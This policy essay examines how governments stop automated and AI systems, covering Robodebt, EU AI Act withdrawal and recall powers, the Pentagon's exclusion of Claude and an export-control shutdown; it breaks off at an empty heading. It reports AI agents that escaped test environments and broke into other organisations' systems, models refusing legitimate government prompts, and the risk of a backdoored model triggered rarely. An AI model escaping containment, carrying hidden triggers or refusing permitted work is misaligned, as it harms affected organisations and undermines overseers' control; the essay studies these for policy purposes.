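Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much can remain after a government stops a system. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to reclaim benefits it said people should not have received. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits. The person had to explain any difference, often with payslips that were years old, and the government issued a debt to anyone who couldn't.

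Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so the system would treat them as having hidden A$13,000.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later, with the government's agreement, the Federal Court declared that Deanna Amato's debt, which had been calculated this way, was invalid. New debts of this kind stopped, but existing ones remained. The government did not promise refunds until May 2020, when it said it would repay A$721 million to 373,000 people.

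Case files from a class action later showed that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In June 2021, a judge approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, nearly six years after the announcement that ended the scheme, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts.

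To pay refunds, officials needed records showing which debts relied on averaging, how much each person had repaid and where to send the money now. Records also mattered for accountability. The royal commission learned that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Deleting the scheme's files when it ended could have destroyed the evidence that victims needed.

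Staffing was also a problem. Before the scheme, staff checked about 20,000 cases a year, partly by asking employers for pay records. At its peak, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. To continue at that rate with proper checks, the agency would have needed roughly 50 times its earlier capacity, plus people to process the refunds, so the realistic alternative was to check far fewer people.

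The American rule, M-25-21, would probably not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" and Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic. It might not have covered SyRI either, since the Dutch court found no sign that SyRI used machine learning in practice. A duty to decommission systems safely should therefore depend on how a system affects people, however simple its software.

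### Steps in decommissioning a public system

These cases suggest that a public body should take the following steps when it ends an automated system. If the system is causing serious harm, the body should stop it first and complete the other steps afterwards.

1. Define what is ending. The decision should name the function, every office and contractor that runs it, and any similar tool that will continue. After the SyRI ruling, Dutch agencies could still pool data under a separate section of the law.
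2. Arrange a replacement. The agency needs trained staff, a budget and a realistic estimate of how many cases people can handle. If it cannot replace the system in time, it should keep paying benefits and delay the checks.
3. Withdraw results that are still in use. Agencies could act on a SyRI risk report for up to two years, so switching off the software would not by itself have stopped investigations. Debt collection should pause at once.
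4. Preserve the evidence. This includes the software or model, its rules and thresholds, test results, legal advice, and a log linking each result to the decision it influenced. Only people reviewing past cases should have access.
5. Find and notify everyone affected. Some will have moved, died or stopped dealing with the agency, and many may not know that a computer played any part in their case.
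6. Review past decisions without waiting for people to apply. The agency should cancel invalid debts, repay money with interest, restore lost benefits and correct any records it has sent to other bodies.
7. Delete personal data once reviews, appeals and lawsuits no longer need it. The agency should set a date, and should ask everyone who received copies to confirm that they have deleted them too, as Rite Aid had to do in the United States.
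8. Close the connections. Technicians should cut off data feeds and revoke accounts, and the supplier should return or delete government data when its contract ends.
9. Publish the reason for the stop, and have someone outside the responsible team check that the agency has completed the other steps. For a temporary stop, the agency should also publish the conditions for restarting. OMB could make this routine by adding a field for the reason to its inventory and keeping retired systems on the list until their past decisions have been reviewed.

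## The EU AI Act's powers to withdraw, recall and disable

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, expressly empowers authorities to take AI systems off the market or disable them, whereas authorities in the earlier cases mostly relied on laws written for other purposes, such as protecting personal data or consumers. National authorities hold the Act's powers over most AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has separate and in some ways weaker powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT.

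### Withdrawal and recall

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines both withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal (point 17) is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall (point 16) applies to systems that deployers already have, and covers any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, as well as "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. A provider can therefore recall a system by switching it off remotely, without having it returned.

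Read literally, the Act's recall power does not cover consumers. Recall applies to systems "made available to deployers", and the Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. An authority could therefore order the recall of a program from a law firm but not from a person who uses it only privately. This gap matters little for a hosted app, because the authority can prohibit the provider from making it available, and the app stops working when the provider's servers stop responding. It matters more for a program that runs entirely on the user's own device.

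### From the stop button to the regulator

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers or screen job applicants. A tool sold to employers to rank CVs is one example.

The employer's staff are the first people who can stop the CV tool. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. What counts as safe depends on the system, as with the minimal risk condition for driverless cars. A CV tool can just stop, provided someone is available to read the applications. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 also requires it to suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities.

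If the provider has reason to believe that the tool breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, and to tell its distributors and customers. No authority needs to be involved, but the weakness of this step is that a company has to conclude that its own product is unlawful.

Under Article 73 the provider must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool that systematically rejected women could count as the last of these. The provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. Until it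 has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, so it can switch the tool off at once but should not patch it first. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

An authority can also act without a report from the company. Under Article 79 of the Act, a country's market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, must evaluate any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk, if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days. The company must take this action for every affected system it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the authority's own country.

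If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must itself provisionally prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and authorities in the other states must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply there too.

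If another member state or the Commission objects to the measure, a separate procedure begins under Article 81. The Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the measure is justified, normally within six months of the original notification. If it approves the measure, all member states must restrict the system; otherwise, the first state must lift the measure.

One country's decision can extend across the EU if nobody objects. The Italian orders against chatbots, by contrast, covered only people in Italy. An authority with few technical staff can benefit from another's investigation, but it may also fail to object to a poor decision because it lacks the time to examine it.

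### What applies in December 2026

Much of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Rule or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
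| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities' powers under Article 79 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

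The provider of the CV tool therefore has no duty under the Act to build in a stop button until December 2027, and it does not yet have to withdraw a faulty version under Article 20. The incident reporting rule in Article 73 is technically in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. In December 2026, Article 79 is useful mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

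Systems first sold before the deadline can remain exempt after it. If the company first sells its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption saves companies from having to rebuild products they have already sold, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

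### A nudification app, from complaint to EU-wide ban

The newest prohibition, added by amendment, covers "nudification" apps. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may supply an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The same amendment bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

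A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. A general image generator with effective filters can therefore stay on the market even if someone occasionally gets around them. The ban excludes realistic pictures in which intimate parts stay covered, so it would not cover many of the bikini images of adults that Grok produced.

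Suppose a small company uses someone else's image model to run a website that promises to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. An authority in one member state receives a complaint on Monday 11 January 2027 and tests the site that week. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, the authority normally has to give the company at least 10 working days to respond before ordering a measure. The dates below assume that there are no public holidays, the authority allows the maximum time for compliance, and the company ignores the order.

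| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The authority receives the complaint |
| 15 January | It tells the company what it intends to order |
| 29 January | The 10 working days for a response end |
| 1 February | It orders the company to withdraw the app and disable existing accounts |
| 22 February | The 15 working days for compliance end |
| 23 February | It bans the app nationally and notifies the Commission and other states |
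| 25 March | If nobody has objected, the measure counts as justified and other states must act |
| 24 April | If someone has objected, the Commission's time to decide ends |

The last two steps are faster than usual because the app involves a prohibited practice. The time for objections falls from three months to 30 days, and the Commission's time to decide falls from six months to 60 days. For an ordinary breach, the two deadlines would be 23 May and 23 August.

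More than ten weeks pass between the complaint and the EU-wide effect, which is a long time for someone whose pictures are circulating at school, but most of the delay is avoidable. The authority can skip the advance hearing if the case is urgent, and it could give the company two days instead of the maximum 15 working days. That could bring the national ban forward to January. The 30-day objection period would still apply, though other authorities can open their own cases in the meantime.

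Regulation 2019/1020 gives authorities another option if a company outside the EU ignores their orders. When a product poses a serious risk and no other measure works, they can order content removed from a website and, if that fails, have access to the site restricted. Such a restriction would resemble the blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia.

Fines may do little to deter such a company, and the order to stop is the more serious threat. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000.

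The company can return to the market if it adds a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person in the photograph. The Act's ban on using such systems does not apply to private users, because they are not deployers, but they may still be committing a crime under national law.

### When the AI Office takes over

A national authority could not use the same procedure against every chatbot, because the Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive power to enforce the Act over two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems, such as ChatGPT, built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The second consists of systems that are, or form part of, the very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated for special supervision. Exceptions to the first group include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing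 and the administration of justice.

The national authority kept responsibility for the app in the example because the company used someone else's model and its own small website. If an image tool on X produced the same pictures, the AI Office would be responsible.

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, though it can move faster and can also open a case on its own initiative. Italy restricted ChatGPT within ten days of a data leak, but a national authority relying on the AI Act could only ask the AI Office to act quickly. It might still be able to act itself under data protection law.

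The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and order a company to retain data. If a company disobeys an order, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding, which closes the case as long as the company keeps them.

It can also order the corrective measures listed in Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, including withdrawal, recall and "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". The list was drawn up with physical goods in mind, and nobody has tested what it means for AI. Rendering a chatbot inoperable could mean closing its interface and leaving the weights in storage. Destroying it could plausibly include deleting the weights, as the US Federal Trade Commission has required, but a company would argue that the model is separate from the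 product.

### A request with a fine behind it

The Act has separate rules for models and systems, and a company can have duties under both, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. Among other duties, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-weight models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

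Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it usually starts by asking for documents. Article 91 requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access to it for that purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the power to stop a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

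- comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take measures against that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Because the dialogue is optional, the Commission could request withdrawal immediately in an emergency.

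The request is closer to an order than its name suggests, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 93 is still weaker than Article 79 in one respect. If a company ignores a national authority under Article 79, the authority must itself ban the system, but Article 93 has no equivalent step for a model whose provider refuses. A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose €8 billion in annual sales by withdrawing its only model, while the maximum fine for refusing would be €1.2 billion. Article 101 has no daily penalty, so the sums alone would not compel the company to comply. A large company would probably do so anyway, because it has other business with European regulators and its customers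 would not want to depend on a model that the Commission wants withdrawn.

The Commission may have more power over the company's chatbot than over the model inside it. It could use the AI Office's powers over systems to prohibit the chatbot and charge the company about €5.5 million for each day it disobeyed, but only if the chatbot itself breached the Act, for example by generating prohibited images. A model that is dangerous because it can plan cyberattacks might breach only the duties for models, and the Commission would then have to rely on Article 93.

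### Recalling a model that runs in Oregon

Article 93 refers to withdrawing or recalling "the model", but the Act defines both words only for AI systems. The definitions are based on a product that passes from manufacturer to shop to customer. Suppose an American company runs a model in a data centre in Oregon, and lawyers in Brussels use a Lyon software firm's legal research assistant, which sends requests to that model.

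The model never left Oregon, so it cannot be returned. But "disabling the use" of it makes sense, because the American company can stop answering requests from the firm in Lyon. The distinction between withdrawal and recall largely disappears with a hosted model, because refusing new customers and cutting off existing ones both mean closing the same interface.

A literal reading causes another difficulty, because recall concerns systems that deployers already have. In this example, the American company's customer is the firm in Lyon, which is itself the provider of a system, and the deployers are the lawyers in Brussels. The American company might argue that its model cannot be recalled because no deployer ever received it. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would make the power to recall a model almost useless for models supplied to other software companies.

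The power to "restrict the making available on the market" fits a hosted model best. The Act defines making available as supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. That covers a model hosted in Oregon that answers requests from Lyon. A restriction can also be temporary, a possibility that the definitions of withdrawal and recall don't mention.

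All these powers apply only within the EU market. The company could keep serving the model to the rest of the world, but it would have to work out which customers are European. The firm in Lyon might try to send its requests through an American affiliate. If the American company had also licensed the weights to a cloud company with servers in Ireland, a complete recall would have to include that copy too. The Act requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it so that regulators have someone to deal with, but a company with no European assets may ignore both the representative and the fine.

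Withdrawal would also harm the firm in Lyon, which has broken no rules. Its assistant would stop working until the firm switched to another model, and Article 93 sets no notice period for customers. The Commission can restrict a model in stages or allow time for a transition, and it should do so unless the danger is immediate.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

As far as is known, the Commission has used its powers over models only to ask questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had asked selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients.

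On 14 October, Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an inquiry (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). During the summer, AI agents from both companies had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

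Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson was more cautious, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisations. Nobody has reported a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

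### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The dispute in these cases is whether the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over what happened. Developers need this exclusion so they can test dangerous abilities before release without first meeting the rules for finished products.

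*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials take an "effect-based" view, under which the exemption stops protecting a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This is sensible as policy, because laboratories are left alone on the grounds that the risk stays inside them. The wording of the exemption gives this view less support, because it depends on when a test takes place, not on what the test causes.

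The Act does not exempt "testing in real-world conditions", but this probably doesn't help the Commission much. The term covers trials that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation to see how a system performs its intended purpose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to be isolated.

A better argument for the Commission is that some of the models had already been released. Faisal lists Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 among the Anthropic models involved, along with an unreleased one, and The Next Web names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of two behind the attack on Hugging Face. If a company was already selling a model in the EU when it ran the test, the test did not take place before the model reached the market. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. The people who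 spoke to Bloomberg seem to have been making a similar argument when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that OpenAI found in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, gives this some support. It exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. A model that helps to build a commercial product, or that breaks into accounts containing personal data, might not meet those conditions.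 But recitals only guide interpretation, and a court could find that the Act's exemption for research excludes such models anyway.

The answer also affects whether regulators hear about future escapes. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report later ones.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power to withdraw or recall a model would be of little use when only the developer runs it, because the developer has not supplied it to anyone in the EU. The Commission could ask the developer to isolate its tests better, or impose a fine, but the Act gives it no clear power to order a company to switch off a model inside its own laboratory.

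## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude and the supplier's power to switch off

A government that is only a customer for an AI system can stop using it without a regulator's powers. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It said it feared, among other things, that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation.

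### The two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, which it accesses through other companies' platforms. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for the Pentagon, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. It kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

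That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

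On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

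### What had to go, and by when

Trump and Hegseth announced the consequences on social media the next day, and the formal designations followed on 3 March.

| Order | Who had to stop | Deadline | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All federal agencies using Claude | Immediately, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon | Blocked in March, held to be retaliation in August |
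| Hegseth's post | Military contractors, suppliers and partners doing any business with Anthropic | Immediately | Blocked in March; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors buying from Anthropic for national security systems | Immediately | Blocked in March, held unlawful in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors using Claude in the department's information systems | Immediately | Upheld in September |

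In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks. Contracts with defence companies had to include the ban too.

Civilian agencies moved faster. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls. Claude kept running for all other users. Unlike the budget office's rule on AI without adequate safeguards, Trump's order did not depend on any assessment of how an agency was using the system.

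The Pentagon could not stop using Claude so quickly, and it needed Anthropic's help to stop at all. Hegseth said that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was demanding Claude for itself while banning contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A gradual exit is sensible when soldiers depend on a system, but it weakens the claim that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic advance notice.

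No single product replaced Claude across the government. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to find out what depended on Claude and identify alternatives. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Contractors had a harder problem with work they had already done with Claude's help. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do when their products included such work.

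The Justice Department later described the ban much more narrowly than Hegseth had, saying that contractors could use Claude for non-military work. The § 3252 designation did not even stop them from using a generally licensed Claude model to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

It is unclear how much of Claude the Pentagon removed. The Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. A preliminary injunction in that case had restored the earlier position on 26 March, while leaving the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according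 to news reports cited by the court. Two months afterwards, the government sent the company an export-control letter about later models.

### Why the courts split

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, § 3252, in the defence act for 2011. It covers the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers manipulation by "any person". Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under the 2018 act.

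On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the first designation. She held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had not shown that it had considered milder measures, and had given Anthropic no chance to answer the accusations beforehand.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. The Pentagon's entire risk analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, who complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had documented a supply-chain concern in two years of working with the company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin said the Pentagon could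 choose any AI supplier but could not impose these wider penalties.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

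Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought this let the company withhold some of the model's functions from the Pentagon. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but Katsas replied that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would need new versions from Anthropic. The majority also allowed the Pentagon to make a "clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

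Much of the split comes from differences in the statutes' wording, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for publicly supporting AI regulation, while Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the measures. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked Anthropic's politics, so she had more evidence of retaliation. Even so, Michael's memo supported both designations, and its complaint about the press makes the majority's explanation hard to accept in full.

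Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 act, it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

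On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Contractors may not wait for the outcome. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

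### What a supplier can stop after delivery

The Pentagon's fear of a shutdown grew partly out of a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

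Anthropic could have stopped the model if it had been hosting it. But Anthropic hands Claude Gov over to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot access it once it is in use. The table is based on sworn statements by Anthropic that the government did not rebut, and on the ordinary powers of a company that hosts its own model.

| What Anthropic can do | Commercial Claude on its own service | Claude Gov after deployment |
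|---|---|---|
| Check requests as they arrive | Yes, with automated safeguards | No |
| Block a request | In some cases | No |
| Shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Change the model | Yes, by replacing it | Only by supplying a new one for the Pentagon to test and approve |
| Enforce its usage policy | By contract and technical means | By contract only |
| Withhold future versions | Yes | Yes |

Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitoring software cannot intervene. The two limits on military use were therefore only promises. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would probably not have known, and even if it had known, it could not have stopped the model.

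The government gradually dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in real time. On 17 March Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later a second declaration discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

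That risk is harder to dismiss, because a supplier could train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare trigger, and tests that did not include the trigger would miss the misbehavior. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before deployment with prompts that resemble its intended uses, but no set of tests can cover everything. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and that an audit of the existing models was not reported to have found any tampering.

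A model can also refuse legitimate work when nobody has sabotaged it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A model already delivered to a customer can have the same fault, because some of its behaviour comes from training, and the customer may then need the supplier to fix it.

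The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Replacing Claude with another company's model therefore changes whom the Pentagon has to trust but leaves the technical risk in place. The companies that run the platforms could also be a risk, because they control the machines and can stop a model that Anthropic cannot reach.

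### A switch for the commander

The Pentagon wants to be able to switch off its own weapons. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits of time and place its commander intended must break off or request more operator input. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

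The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve most new kinds before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive would apply to Claude if the Pentagon built it into an autonomous weapon, which is one of the uses Anthropic prohibited, but not when an analyst uses Claude to summarise intelligence.

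There is a good case for giving this switch to a commander and denying it to the supplier. Stopping a system can be more dangerous than letting it run, for instance if it is defending a ship against missiles. The commander can see the situation and answers to an elected president, while the supplier may know nothing about the operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit, which would be unworkable in combat. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

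But a commander's switch protects people only when the commander wants to use it. It can stop a weapon that attacks the wrong target, but it doesn't help against a surveillance system that does what officials ask. Limits in a supplier's contract can give some protection there, particularly if the law is out of date. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model is likely to fail. The Pentagon can answer that Congress and the courts should set limits on surveillance, and that its own testing should decide whether a weapon is reliable. That is fair in principle, but the directive is department policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress.

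The Pentagon argues convincingly that no supplier should be able to turn off a weapon during an attack, but Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's contract terms is much weaker. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help with a handover, so the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. Punishing a supplier for stating its limits could make the next one less willing to admit what its model cannot safely do.

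Under a safer arrangement, the supplier would have no access to models it had already delivered, the buyer would test every replacement, and the supplier would have to give notice before ending support. The Pentagon already had the first two safeguards. It could also keep a second company's model ready for use. It would still depend on Anthropic for better versions of Claude, though it can run an old version without the company's help.

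## The 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department left the company little choice but to do so for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days after their release, the department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use them without a licence. Both are hosted models, so Anthropic could cut off all their users within hours. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

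### From release to return

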